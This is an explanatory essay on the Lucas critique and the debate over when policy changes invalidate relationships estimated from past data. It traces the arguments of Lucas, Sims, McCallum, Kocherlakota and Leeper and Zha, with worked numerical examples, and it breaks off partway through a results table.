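# Modest policy interventions and when the Lucas critique matters in practice

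## Lucas's argument against judging new policies by past relationships

The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), holds that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy is a poor guide to what would happen under another. People decide how much to spend, invest or charge partly based on what the government does and what they expect it to do next. When policy changes, their decisions change, and so does the relationship estimated from those decisions.

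Lucas was criticizing how economists compared policies. They had fitted large systems of equations to postwar data, then used them to simulate the effects of different paths for taxes, spending or money. Lucas held that these simulations "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the actual effects of the alternatives. The argument became famous through the case of the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his *Award ceremony speech* for Lucas's 1995 Nobel Prize, Lars Svensson said that governments in the 1970s let inflation rise in the hope of a lasting gain in employment, but the relationship shifted and there was no lasting gain.

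Economists have argued ever since about how often the critique matters in practice. If it always mattered, almost no policy advice drawn from past data would be reliable. Anyone who extends past trends in AI progress to predict how a proposed law would change them faces the same difficulty.

### The basic terms

A reduced-form relationship is a statistical pattern that a researcher estimates from past data without modelling the decisions that produced it. For example, a researcher might find that households have tended to spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, without asking why.

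A vector autoregression, or VAR, is a model that predicts each of several variables from past values of all of them. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, used quarterly US data from 1960 to 2000 to build one with three equations, which predict inflation, unemployment and the interest rate from the previous four quarters of all three. This simple version is reduced-form, meaning that it estimates how the variables relate to their past values without explicitly modeling households or firms.

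A policy rule is the regular way policymakers set policy in response to circumstances. The best-known example is the Taylor rule, which the US Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* describes as an approximation of how it set its interest rate from 1987 through 1992. When inflation is at its 2 percent target and the economy is at full capacity, the rule prescribes an interest rate of 4 percent. If inflation rises to 3 percent and nothing else changes, the prescribed rate rises to 5.5 percent.

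Real policymakers depart from any such formula. A policy shock is a departure that the public could not have predicted, such as an interest rate of 6 percent when everyone had good reason to expect 5.5. A policy regime consists of the rule and the usual size and pattern of these shocks. Two central banks that follow the Taylor rule therefore have different regimes if one seldom strays from it by more than half a point and the other often strays by three points.

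A regime change is a lasting switch from one regime to another. The Nobel Prize's *The art of distinguishing between cause and effect in the macroeconomy* (2011), a leaflet for the general public, opens with questions about the effects of a temporary increase in the interest rate and of a permanent change in a central bank's inflation target. The permanent change is a regime change, while the temporary increase can easily be part of the existing regime.

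The last term is rational expectations, an idea that the economist John Muth proposed in the early 1960s. In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, Thomas Sargent defines it as the claim that outcomes do not differ systematically from what people expected. Farmers, for example, decide how much to plant based on the price they expect at harvest. Under rational expectations they will often get the price wrong, but they will not guess too high year after year. The assumption allows large errors and rules out only predictable ones.

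### The syllogism

Lucas described his whole essay as the elaboration of a single syllogism, and it has two premises.

The first premise is that an econometric model consists of people's decision rules. An equation for total consumption summarises how households' spending depends on their income, and an equation for investment summarises how firms respond to taxes, interest rates and demand. Lucas adds that these rules are optimal, meaning that each person uses the best rule available in their situation.

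The second premise is that the best decision rule depends on how the things that matter to the decision-maker behave over time. For example, a farmer who plants according to last year's price is being sensible as long as high prices tend to last. If the government starts to set the price afresh every spring, last year's price no longer helps predict this year's, and a sensible farmer stops using it. The best way to forecast the price has changed, even though the farmer's tastes, land and skill have not.

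Decision-makers take government policy into account, so a change in policy changes their decision rules and therefore the equations of the model.

Lucas's logic is hard to fault, and it holds even if people don't optimise perfectly, as long as they respond in some regular way to the policy they expect. But it shows only that the equations will change, not by how much, and a forecaster can tolerate a small change. Lucas knew this, and used worked examples to argue that the changes could be large. In one, on a tax credit for business investment, he calculated that the true stimulus might be several times the standard estimate.

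### Policy as a rule

The traditional approach, as Lucas set it out, describes the economy with one equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy (output, prices, employment), x is the set of policy variables and other outside forces, and ε is random disturbance. The numbers that a statistician estimates, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend, are represented by θ. Once the statistician has θ, they can evaluate a policy simply by choosing any future path for x and using the equation to calculate the resulting path of y.

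This only works if θ stays the same whatever path x takes, and Lucas thought economic theory gave every reason to doubt that it does. He also saw something incoherent in letting x follow any path at all. People cannot plan sensibly for the future without some view of how taxes or prices are likely to behave, so those whose decisions shape θ must already hold such a view. The traditional approach assumes that they keep it even after the facts have changed.

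He therefore proposed a pair of equations:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

In the first equation, policy responds to the state of the economy according to the parameters λ, plus a disturbance η. For the Taylor rule, λ would include the 2 percent target and the strength of the response to inflation, and η would be the unexpected half point. The second equation is the old one with θ replaced by θ(λ), which means that the numbers describing people's behaviour depend on the rule policymakers follow. Estimates of these numbers from past data describe how people behaved under the rule of that time and need not hold under any other.

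A new policy rule then affects the economy in two ways. It changes the path of taxes or interest rates, and it changes how people respond to any given path. The traditional simulation includes only the first effect. To include both, an economist has to know the whole function θ(λ), but a period with one unchanging rule provides only one point on it. The economist has to infer the rest from other regimes or from a theory of why people behave as they do.

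Lucas also thought a great deal depended on how the change comes about. If policymakers openly adopt a new rule and the public understands it, an economist has some hope of working out the new θ. If the change comes through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, Lucas thought people would notice it only gradually, perhaps at first as extra noise, and that their response would be impossible to predict. He claimed that outsiders can predict the public's response only when they and the public understand the policy in the same way.

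The notation also shows an ambiguity in the syllogism's conclusion that "any" change in policy will alter the model. In the equations, a policy is a value of λ, so a change in policy means a change in λ. A single unusual decision is a value of η that leaves λ unchanged, and the formal argument does not imply that θ must then change. Christopher Sims later based an objection on roughly this point.

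### A permanent supplement to income

Lucas's simplest example concerns household spending, where he thought both the theory and the evidence were unusually good. It starts from Milton Friedman's idea that people spend in proportion to their permanent income, the steady flow that is worth as much as the income they expect to receive. If k is the proportion they spend, a lasting rise of one dollar in income raises spending by k dollars, while a one-time windfall of one dollar raises it by very little.

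Households cannot see their future income, so they must forecast it. Suppose that income has a lasting part, which drifts up and down by random steps, and a transitory part, which is gone by the next year. Muth had shown that the best forecast is then a weighted average of present and past income, in which each year's weight is a fixed fraction ω of the following year's weight. (Lucas also writes this fraction as λ, but it is unrelated to the λ in the policy rule.) When most ups and downs are transitory, ω is close to 1, and a single good year hardly changes the forecast.

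Putting this forecast into Friedman's theory gives an equation for consumption c in terms of observed income y:

c(t) = k(1 − β)y(t) + kβ(1 − ω)[y(t) + ωy(t−1) + ω²y(t−2) + …] + u(t)

β is the factor by which households discount the future, a number slightly below 1, and u is random variation. An economist could find this equation by trial and error without knowing Friedman's work. It would fit well and continue to do so as long as income kept behaving the same way.

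Now the government begins to pay the household a fixed supplement, x̄, every year from year T onwards, and the household knows that the payment is permanent. Its permanent income rises by x̄ straight away, so its spending rises by kx̄ straight away. The standard method, which adds the supplement to income and runs the estimated equation, predicts that in year t spending will have risen by only

kx̄(1 − βω^(t−T+1))

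To illustrate the size of the gap with made-up numbers, suppose the supplement is $1,000 a year, with k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and ω = 0.6. The household actually spends an extra $900 from the first year.

| Year of the supplement | Predicted rise in spending | Actual rise in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $387 | $900 |
| 2 | $592 | $900 |
| 3 | $715 | $900 |
| 10 | $895 | $900 |

In the past, a household whose income rose could not tell whether the rise would last, so it held back on spending for a few years. The equation's coefficients reflect that caution, but a household that knows a supplement is permanent has no reason to be cautious. The statistician estimated the equation correctly, and more data from the same period would not have helped.

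The prediction in this example eventually becomes correct, but Lucas showed that the error can also be permanent. If the supplement grows steadily, the household takes the future growth into account at once, and the equation's prediction never catches up. With the same made-up numbers and growth of 2 percent a year, the predicted effect settles at about 60 percent of the true one. Lucas also considered supplements that vary at random around zero. A household that knows about them will treat its latest income as a less reliable signal, so ω changes, and the old equation keeps mispredicting how much spending fluctuates.

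All of this assumes that the household understands the policy. If it instead sees its income go up and takes the rise for one of the usual fluctuations, it will apply its usual forecast and, on Lucas's own equations, spend exactly what the old relationship predicts. Lucas considered policies that people do not understand in advance, and conceded that people can be fooled some of the time. But he argued that economists have no good way of knowing how people will interpret such a policy, and so have no reason to expect the old equation to be accurate. This is a weaker claim than the one he made about announced policies, where he could show that the forecast was wrong.

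### Forecasting and policy evaluation

Lucas thought that the large economic models forecast well over short horizons and would get better at it. He wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for forecasting but "fundamental" for comparing policy rules.

To explain how a model can forecast well yet be useless for judging new policies, Lucas starts with what forecasters did. They behaved as if the parameters θ drifted. They made little use of data from before 1947, although more data would always help if θ were fixed. They also re-estimated their equations often, and when recent predictions had all erred in the same direction, they shifted the equation to compensate.

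A forecaster can cope with drift in the model's parameters, θ, over short periods, because they do not move far in a quarter and the next round of data allows a correction. A long simulation has no such corrections, and the drift accumulates without limit. A model can therefore forecast well one quarter ahead while its long-run simulations are worthless, so good short-term forecasts are not evidence that it can evaluate policy.

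The later record of VARs is consistent with this. When Stock and Watson tested their three-variable model on the years 1985 to 2000, its typical error in predicting unemployment two years ahead was 0.78 percentage points, compared with 1.12 for a forecast of no change. They re-estimated the model every quarter as new data came in, much as Lucas's forecasters had done. The test did not involve predicting the effect of a new policy rule.

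Governments often want to forecast what will happen if they take a stated action, sometimes only over the next year or so. These conditional forecasts fall between pure forecasting and the comparison of rules. Lucas rejected the hope that people will adjust slowly enough for the old equations to work over such short periods, calling it "both false and misleading". He argued that some policies change behaviour at once, as when the government announces that a tax surcharge is temporary. Where behaviour changes slowly, the policy still does damage eventually, which an adviser who looks only a few quarters ahead will miss.

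His second point is a sound warning against short horizons, but it does not show that the short-run forecast is wrong. His first point does show this for policies that people recognise as new or temporary when they arrive. Its implications are less clear for a quarter-point move in interest rates of a kind the public has seen many times. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Empirical Macroeconomics* (2011) treats VARs as suitable for estimating the likely effects of policy shocks "absent a change in policy regime". Stock and Watson likewise separate one-off surprises under an unchanged rule from changes in the rule itself. They accept that a change in the rule may in general shift every coefficient in the model, but add that the practical importance of this for VARs "is a matter of debate".

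## Sims's reply: most policy actions follow a familiar rule

Many economists thought Lucas had ruled out ordinary policy advice. In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, Sims (1982) wrote that academic macroeconomists now considered "discredited" the old practice of simulating several policies and recommending the best one. In *Monetary Policy Models*, Sims recalled that many of his colleagues had thought that setting monetary policy from month to month was trivial or irrelevant, and that economists had nothing useful to say about it.

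Central bankers still had to choose an interest rate every few weeks. Sims thought economists could help them because Lucas's argument, though valid, seldom mattered much for such decisions.

### Why estimated relationships drift and seldom jump

William Brainard and George Perry set out Sims's argument in the *Editors' Summary* of Brookings Papers on Economic Activity (1982). Sims accepted Lucas's point that a new policy rule changes a model's equations. His reply concerns how often and how quickly this happens.

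Sims's first premise is that permanent rule changes are rare and not the most important kind of policy choice. Most policy actions carry out a rule that is fixed or changes slowly. For example, a central bank that raises its interest rate by a quarter point because inflation has picked up is following its usual rule.

Sims also argued that people would seldom believe an announced policy change was permanent, whereas the household in Lucas's clearest cases knows that it is. He gave three reasons.

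One is democratic politics. Policy in a democracy comes out of bargaining among many policymakers, and the result is hard to predict even if each of them sticks to their own rule. The public knows that whoever wins the argument this year may lose it next year.

Policymakers are also tempted to go back on their word. Announcing a rule can bring benefits right away, while the drawbacks come later, when they have to follow it. A central bank that promises low inflation might hold down wage demands at once, and then find it convenient to cut interest rates before an election. People who expect this distrust the promise from the start.

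The last reason is that sensible policymakers learn slowly, adjusting policy as evidence builds up about the effects of their past actions and about changes in the economy. A sudden and complete switch would be unusual for them, so even someone who could instantly work out the best response to a new rule would be wise to wait and see.

If all this is right, the rules change gradually, the public's view of them changes even more gradually, and the relationships between policy and the economy therefore drift too. Sims saw no more reason to expect sudden jumps in these relationships from changing expectations than from gradual changes in technology or institutions. He concluded that the critique was "a cautionary footnote" to econometric policy analysis rather than a deep objection to it.

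Sims's argument supports short forecasts much better than long ones, since nothing in it contradicts Lucas's warning that drift ruins long simulations. The three reasons for doubt also apply more to announced policies than to policies already in effect. People may well ignore a finance minister's plan for a new tax, but they'll notice the tax once it starts to come out of their wages.

### Treating policy actions as shocks

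Sims had his own criticisms of the large models that Lucas had attacked. He thought they summarised historical experience well and made useful forecasts, but that their builders had no good grounds for the theoretical restrictions they imposed. The builders also treated taxes and the money supply as if policymakers set them without responding to the economy. A central bank may raise interest rates because it expects inflation, and if a model leaves this out, its estimates mix the effect of policy on the economy with the effect of the economy on policy.

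Sims proposed what he called reduced-form policy analysis, which uses a VAR. Every variable has its own equation, and a policy action is a disturbance to the equation for the money supply or the interest rate. A forecaster can impose a disturbance and calculate what usually follows, or work backwards from somebody else's forecast to the disturbances needed to produce it.

It's hard to tell which disturbances policymakers cause. A common test, Granger causality, checks whether past values of one variable help predict another. Sims described a theoretical economy in which this test gives the wrong answer. The money supply passively follows demand, and households change how much money they hold when they expect their income to change, so money moves before income and appears to cause it. He also found, in actual data, that money no longer helped predict output once he added interest rates to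 the model.

In 1982 Sims concluded that historical data could not show which variables policymakers control. This is a problem for his own method, because an unexpected rise in interest rates could come from a central bank decision or from a sudden increase in demand for loans, and the two have different consequences. An adviser who wants to know the effect of the decision has to separate the two causes.

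Sims (1986) returned to the problem and took a more hopeful view. He argued that any model used for making decisions needs identifying assumptions, which let an economist isolate the effect of a choice from everything else. All such assumptions are uncertain, but he thought those in a VAR had the advantage that economists can measure their uncertainty. He then showed how to identify a small VAR for analysing monetary policy. This deals with a different problem from Lucas's. Even if a model is perfectly identified and correctly measures the effects of past policy shocks, people could respond differently to the next one.

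### Can a change of regime come as a complete surprise?

Sims and several other economists also saw a logical problem in Lucas's examples. Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon developed the argument in a 1982 paper. In Lucas's example of a permanent income supplement, the government does something the household thought impossible, yet the household is then certain that nothing will ever change again.

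If governments change their rules from time to time, people with rational expectations, which are not systematically wrong, must have given such changes some probability beforehand. After a change, they must also give some probability to its reversal. A once-and-for-all change that nobody thought possible is therefore incoherent as a description of policy.

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) describes the solution that Cooley and his colleagues proposed. Anything that changes in a partly unpredictable way, including a policy rule, "should be modeled as a sequence of random variables". Cooley and his colleagues therefore put a probability distribution over all the possible rules. A policy intervention is then a run of actual policy settings, and people always allow for a return to earlier policy. Leeper and Zha also introduce a statistic for judging whether an action is unusual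 enough to shift people's beliefs.

Lucas's income supplement shows how much doubt about a policy's permanence can matter. In the earlier hypothetical example, the $1,000 supplement raised first-year spending by $900, while the old equation predicted $387. If the household instead sees a 5 percent chance each year that the government will abolish the supplement for good, it spends only about $462 more on the same assumptions. With a 10 percent chance, it spends about $310 more. The 5 percent chance removes most of the equation's first-year error, and the 10 percent chance reverses it, so the equation predicts too much. By the third year, the equation predicts an increase of $715, which is far too high even if the household still sees only a 5 percent risk.

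Herschel Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, made the same point with a story about engineering students:

y(t+1) = a₀ + a₁E(t)x(t+1) − a₂x(t) + ε(t+1)

Here y is the number of engineers who graduate, x is the cost of studying engineering, which depends on policy, and E(t)x(t+1) is the cost people expect next year. A high cost today discourages students from enrolling. A high expected cost next year encourages them to enrol now instead of waiting. This second effect is weaker, so a₂ is larger than a₁. In the simplest case, the cost equals a constant b plus random variation, and b represents the policy regime.

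Suppose that a $1,000 increase in today's cost reduces the number of graduates by 100, and that an expected increase of $1,000 next year raises that number by 80. If people expect the cost to return to normal next year, there will be 100 fewer graduates. If they think the increase is permanent, there is no point in waiting, and there will be only 20 fewer. If they expect half of it to last, there will be 60 fewer. In general, the fall is a₂ − ρa₁, where ρ is the share of a change in b that people expect to persist into next year.

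Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended estimating a₁ and a₂ and then simulating the economy with a different constant b. In this example, their method gives a fall of 20. Grossman pointed out that this is correct for an alternative history in which the cost had always been $1,000 higher. But a government considering raising the cost wants to forecast what will happen when b changes, and that depends on how long people expect the change to last.

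The example also gives Sims some support. To forecast the effect of ordinary variation in cost under a fixed regime, Grossman needed only a regression of graduates on cost, without a separate estimate of a₁. He could even use a regression to forecast the effect of a change of regime, but only if the data included earlier changes and the economist could observe them.

Sargent admitted that the approach he shared with Lucas had an "internal contradiction". According to Grossman, he defended it anyway because he thought the alternative would "subvert normative economics", the practice of recommending policies. If people already know the odds of every possible policy change, the policymaker's choice is one more random draw, and an adviser has no free choice to influence. This is a reasonable defence of a simplification, but it doesn't make the simplification a good guide to what happens when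 a real government changes policy.

The consistency argument doesn't prove that Sims was right about how much behaviour changes. People can give a new regime some probability in advance and still change their behaviour a great deal when they see signs of it. The forecaster needs to know how far a particular action moves those probabilities.

### The Reagan administration's forecast

Sims tried his method on the economic forecast in the 1982 *Economic Report of the President*. The Reagan administration's forecast covered 1982 through 1984 and assumed that the administration would carry out its policies.

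Sims estimated a quarterly VAR with six variables: the money supply, the price level, real output, federal spending, federal revenue and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. All except the interest rate were growth rates. He let the model's parameters drift and updated them each quarter using the Kalman filter. The model can therefore follow a gradual shift in behaviour but does not predict a sudden one, which matches his view of how the economy changes.

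Sims then compared the VAR's projections with the administration's. The official forecast differed from what past experience suggested, so he calculated which disturbances would move the VAR's projections to match it. Many combinations could do this, and he looked for the one least unlikely given historical experience, which in effect gave the administration the benefit of the doubt.

Even that combination was clearly biased towards good news. Real output, for example, had to exceed the historical pattern repeatedly. A forecaster might fairly assume one lucky surprise, but a long run of them is much less likely.

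The administration might have replied that its policies were a break with the past, so past patterns no longer applied. Some economists believed that a credible promise of slow money growth would quickly end inflation and lower interest rates, allowing output to grow fast. But the official numbers did not fit that theory either. In those numbers, inflation and interest rates fell slowly, while the velocity of money (how often the average dollar is spent in a year) rose rapidly. Under the theory, output could have grown quickly without an exceptional rise in velocity.

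Sims concluded that the policies were unlikely to have their intended effects and that the administration's projections for the policy variables themselves, such as spending and money growth, were implausible. Brookings Papers on Economic Activity reported that, more generally, he thought governments were unlikely to carry out announced policies that were far from historical experience, and that the effects of such policies were uncertain.

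### McCallum's objections

Bennett McCallum defended Lucas in an October 1982 lecture, *Macroeconomics After a Decade of Rational Expectations*. He agreed that genuine changes of regime are extremely rare, and that most actions are what Sims called "normal policymaking". He also agreed that structural models were unlikely to predict accurately what happens while an economy moves from one rule to another. But he said that Lucas and Sargent had never claimed to do this. They aimed to compare how an economy would behave under different rules after it had settled down.

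McCallum then asked how a VAR could help even with routine decisions. If a central bank's goals never changed and it knew exactly how the economy worked, its best rule would never change, so it would have no use for new calculations. But nobody knows exactly how the economy works, and it is probably changing, so policymakers can gain by re-estimating their models. As long as policymakers' goals stay the same, people's expectations may shift only "slowly and gently", and a VAR may not be badly wrong.

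McCallum found Sims's argument plausible but "not extremely consequential". It implies that VARs can help policymakers only if they keep behaving roughly as before, and it provides no way to judge a substantially different policy that a government intends to maintain. He added that, even for routine decisions, Sims had given no compelling reason to prefer VARs to the structural methods that Lars Hansen and Sargent had developed.

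McCallum's main objection was to the Reagan exercise. The administration had announced plans that broke substantially with past policy. Sims had justified using a VAR by arguing that the public would discount the rhetoric and treat the actual course of policy "as if it were a disturbance to the existing probabilistic structure". McCallum replied that if the public is right to discount the rhetoric, no real change of regime is coming, and Sims is evaluating a policy change while assuming there is none. If the public is wrong, Sims is relying on it to get policy systematically wrong, which he showed no inclination to assume elsewhere.

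This is a good objection, but belief need not be all or nothing. Suppose one in five announced breaks with the past turns out to be lasting. People who give the Reagan plans a one-in-five chance of lasting are then making no systematic mistake, though they will look too sceptical whenever a government follows through. At first they'll behave much as they did before, and a VAR may describe their behaviour well. Cooley and his colleagues had this situation in mind, and it falls between McCallum's two cases.

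This protects Sims's argument only for a while, though. Each quarter that the government keeps to its new course, people have more reason to believe in it, and the VAR becomes less reliable. The public would probably notice the change within three years, so Sims's claim that the policies would fail if carried out is weaker than it looks. His finding that the official forecast required an unlikely run of good luck under past patterns is much stronger, since it does not depend on how people would respond to a new regime.

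McCallum also disagreed with Sims about what economists should encourage. Policymakers already concentrate on today's problem and neglect the past and the future, and he worried that Sims's approach would make this worse. He wanted economists to study sustained rules, because he thought the most they could hope to do well was understand the effects of such rules. The concern is reasonable, though it isn't an argument against the accuracy of a VAR. A central bank could find a good excuse for a slightly low interest rate at every meeting and end up with a rule that nobody would have chosen.

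McCallum's limit on VARs has also held up, with one qualification. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that in a broad family of models economists can use regression evidence to work out the effects of a new rule if they know the effects of both surprise changes in current policy and news about future policy. Evidence from past surprises alone is not enough because, as McKay and Wolf explain, announcing a new rule generally affects people's decisions differently from a sequence of surprises.

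### Kocherlakota's defence of regression

Sims argued largely from how politics and central banking work. Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, later turned some of Sims's core ideas into a formal model in *Practical Policy Evaluation* (2018). He had in mind recurring decisions, such as whether to raise interest rates by a quarter point, whether to let large banks pay dividends, or how to set the annual budget.

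Sims describes such decisions as a game between the government and the private sector. At the start of each period, everyone can see the state of the economy. The government then privately learns something about its own preferences, for example how much its current members dislike inflation, and chooses an action. People see the action and respond, based partly on what they expect the government to do later. Their response helps determine inflation, employment and other outcomes.

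The result depends on two assumptions. One, which Kocherlakota calls full support, is that the government's private preferences vary enough to explain any action it could take. If the central bank raises rates by more than expected, people conclude that its members are unusually worried about inflation this time, not that it has adopted a new strategy, so their expectations about future policy stay the same. Kocherlakota calls this the "safe-to-deviate principle" in VoxEU's *Practical macroeconomic policy evaluation* (2018), where he explains the idea without the mathematics.

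The other assumption is that, in a given state of the economy, these changes in preferences affect the economy only through the action the government takes. Past decisions then work like a series of experiments. The government took different actions in similar economic conditions because its preferences had changed, so comparing the outcomes shows what difference the action made.

Suppose a central bank is deciding whether to raise rates when inflation is at 3 percent and unemployment at 4 percent. It finds past occasions when conditions were similar and separates those when it raised rates from those when it did not. It scores the outcomes by its current goals, averages the scores in each group, and chooses the action with the higher average. Kocherlakota proves that, with unlimited data, this method gives the bank its best choice. The bank needs to know how people respond but not why, so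 it doesn't need a structural model.

Real governments have limited data and may never have faced exactly the same conditions. Kocherlakota would let them fill the gaps with economic theory, for example by assuming that the response to a rate rise is proportional to its size. A government with private information about the economy must also account for that information when it compares past occasions. If its preferences tend to persist and the public cannot see them, it needs a measure of the public's beliefs about them, such as asset prices or surveys.

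Kocherlakota considers a version of Lucas's consumption example in which the government sets a tax each period to suit its changing objectives. "None of the Lucas tax proposals are possible" in that setting, he writes, because the government can only choose the current period's tax. He does not claim to have refuted Lucas, and he offers no view on how well structural models predict the effects of a new regime.

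The argument depends heavily on the assumption of full support. In the model, people attribute even a very unusual action to unusual preferences, however unlikely those preferences are. Real people would surely wonder whether the rules had changed. If a central bank that normally moves in quarter points raised its rate by five points, a new regime would be a more natural explanation than an exceptionally anxious committee. The regression would be of little use then anyway, because the bank would have no similar occasions to compare.

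Kocherlakota says that a government can use regression to improve on its past mistakes, whereas one that follows its old rule will repeat them. This works for a single decision. But suppose a central bank discovers that it has usually raised rates too late, and starts raising them earlier every time. Each increase is within the range of past experience, but the bank now follows a different rule. People will eventually notice and stop responding in the way the bank estimated.

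## Leeper and Zha's test for a modest intervention

People may take a while to notice that a central bank has changed its rule. Leeper and Zha built a small model economy to calculate how long they take and how wrong a forecast based on past relationships becomes in the meantime. They used the model to develop a simple check that an adviser can run on a real policy proposal.

Leeper and Zha wanted to know which policies an adviser can still analyze with an ordinary linear model, such as a VAR, and data from a period with a single regime. The adviser can't model how the public keeps revising its view of the regime, as it does in the real economy.

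### A public that sees the money supply but not the regime

Policymakers in the model control the money supply, and in any month they follow one of two rules:

Regime 1: g(t) = 0.0005 + 0.800g(t−1) + 0.0015e(t)

Regime 2: g(t) = 0.0007 + 0.932g(t−1) + 0.0015e(t)

Here g is the growth of the money supply over the month, and e is the policy shock, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A shock of 1 adds 0.15 percentage points to the month's money growth. On average, money grows by 3.04 percent a year under Regime 1 and 13.08 percent under Regime 2.

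The regime switches at random. Regime 1 has a 1 in 360 chance of ending each month, so it lasts 30 years on average. Regime 2 has a 1 in 120 chance, so it lasts 10 years on average. This answers the objection that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon raised against Lucas's examples, because nobody in this economy thinks either regime is impossible or will last forever.

People know both rules and the chances of a switch. They see money growth every month but never learn which regime produced it. If money grows faster than usual, they may be seeing a positive shock under Regime 1 or an ordinary month under Regime 2.

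Their beliefs matter because of the way firms set prices. Firms choose prices before they know the month's money supply, and changing prices is costly, so they look ahead:

p(t) = αp(t−1) + (1 − α)(1 − αβ)E(t−1)[m(t) + αβm(t+1) + (αβ)²m(t+2) + …]

In this equation, p is the price level and m is the money supply, both in logarithms, and E(t−1) is what firms expected a month earlier. β is a discount factor, and α measures how costly it is to change prices, from 0 (free) to 1 (impossibly expensive). Leeper and Zha set α at 0.9 so that changes in beliefs could have large effects.

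Output is money minus prices, y = m − p. When money grows unexpectedly, prices lag and output rises. But if firms believe that Regime 2 has arrived, they expect far more money in future and raise their prices in advance, which leaves output lower than it would otherwise be.

### Updating beliefs by hand

Suppose people start with a 2 percent belief in Regime 2 and revise it every month using Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of Regime 2 divided by the probability of Regime 1:

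new odds = old odds × L

L is how many times likelier the month's money growth is under Regime 2 than under Regime 1. Since shocks have the same spread in both regimes,

L = exp[(e₁² − e₂²)/2]

where e₁ is the shock that would explain the month's money growth under Regime 1, and e₂ is the shock that would explain it under Regime 2.

Now suppose policymakers remain in Regime 1 but add a shock of 2/3 every month for four years. Money growth starts at 0.0025, the Regime 1 average. In the first month it rises to 0.0005 + 0.0020 + 0.0010 = 0.0035.

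Under Regime 1 people would have expected 0.0025, so e₁ is 0.667. Under Regime 2 they would have expected 0.0007 + 0.932 × 0.0025 = 0.00303. The remaining 0.00047 is 0.313 standard deviations, so e₂ is 0.313. L is therefore exp[(0.444 − 0.098)/2], or 1.19. The odds of Regime 2 rise by 19 percent, from 0.0204 to 0.0243, and its probability rises from 2 to 2.4 percent.

One month like this hardly matters, but the next raises the odds by another 22 percent, and each later month raises them by 23 to 25 percent. If people ignore the chance that the regime switches while they are watching, their beliefs change as follows.

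| Month | Money growth in the month | Belief in Regime 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 0.62% | 7% |
| 12 | 0.72% | 21% |
| 18 | 0.74% | 49% |
| 24 | 0.75% | 78% |

People's beliefs shift away from Regime 1 after about a year and a half. Allowing for regime switches makes this shift happen about two months earlier and keeps people from ever becoming completely certain. After four years in the full model, they still give Regime 1 a 4 percent chance.

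Leeper and Zha compared this with a shock of 8 in each of the first four months and nothing afterwards. The shocks add up to 32 in both cases. A shock of 8 is extremely improbable under either regime, but slightly less so under Regime 2. After one month people give Regime 2 about a 25 percent chance, and after two months they are almost certain of it.

When the shocks stop in the fifth month, money growth falls from 3.8 percent to 3.1 percent. Under Regime 2, where growth fades more slowly, people would have expected 3.6 percent. The gap is about three and a half standard deviations, so L is only 0.0024.

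Belief in Regime 2 fades quickly because people know that regimes can switch. Regime 2 has a 1 in 120 chance of ending each month, so the odds in its favour can't exceed 119 to 1 at the start of a month. Multiplying 119 by 0.0024 gives odds of 0.29, so belief in Regime 2 falls to 22 percent in the fifth month and below 1 percent in the sixth. If people thought regimes never changed, the four huge shocks would have kept them believing in Regime 2 for decades.

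### Measuring the effect of a change in beliefs

An intervention is a chosen sequence of policy shocks, such as 48 shocks of 2/3. The adviser chooses it, but to the public it looks like ordinary random variation. Leeper and Zha split its effect on a variable x, such as output, into two parts:

Direct effects = E[x | intervention, Regime 1 throughout] − E[x | Regime 1 throughout]

Total effects = E[x | intervention] − E[x | Regime 1 throughout]

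Expectations-formation effects = total effects − direct effects

The direct effects are what happens if everyone remains sure of Regime 1. An adviser with a VAR can calculate them by adding up the usual responses to each shock. If C(s) is the usual response of x to a shock of 1 after s months, the direct effect K months after the start is

η = C(0)e(T+K) + C(1)e(T+K−1) + … + C(K−1)e(T+1)

where T is the month before the intervention begins. In the model economy, a single shock of 1 raises output by a little over 0.3 percent after seven months, and the effect then fades.

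The total effects include people's responses to changes in their beliefs about the policy regime. The adviser's model omits these responses, called expectations-formation effects, so they measure both the adviser's error and the size of the problem Lucas described.

Since the adviser can't calculate this error, Leeper and Zha proposed judging its likely size from the direct effects. Their modesty statistic is

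Z = η / √[C(0)² + C(1)² + … + C(K−1)²]

The denominator is the standard deviation of the effect that ordinary random shocks would have over the same K months. A Z of 1 means the intervention moves output as much as a typical run of shocks does under the current regime. Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest, for a given variable and horizon, if Z is well inside the range from −2 to 2. Random shocks alone would produce a value outside that range about one time in twenty.

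The reasoning is that people have no cause to suspect a new regime if what they see is typical of the old one. The idea resembles an "implausibility index" that Thomas Doan, Robert Litterman and Sims proposed in 1984. It also offers a more precise way to make the kind of judgement Sims made about the Reagan administration's forecast.

The formula also shows why persistence matters. If every shock has the same lasting effect on a variable, all the Cs are equal, and a constant shock of size a repeated for K months gives Z = a√K. Z grows with K because shocks in one direction add up faster than random shocks, which partly cancel out. With a = 2/3 and K = 48, Z is 4.6, close to the 4.53 that Leeper and Zha report for prices. By this rough formula, a constant shock of only 0.29 reaches the threshold of 2 after four years.

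### Small persistent shocks and large brief ones

Leeper and Zha simulated several interventions and measured the results after four years. All figures below are in standard deviations of direct effects, so the direct effects are also the modesty statistics.

| Intervention | Direct effect on prices | Direct effect on output | Expectations-formation effect on prices | Expectations-formation effect on output |
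|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regimes far apart** | | | | |
| Shocks of 2/3 for 48 months | 4.53 | 3.45 | 0.86 | −3.50 |
| Shocks of 8 for 4 months | 5.34 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Shocks of 1/3 for 48 months | 2.07 | 1.61 | 0.16 | −0.63 |
| Shocks of 2/3 for 48 months, Regime 2 lasts 1 year on average | 4.53 | 3.45 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| **Regimes closer together** | | | | |
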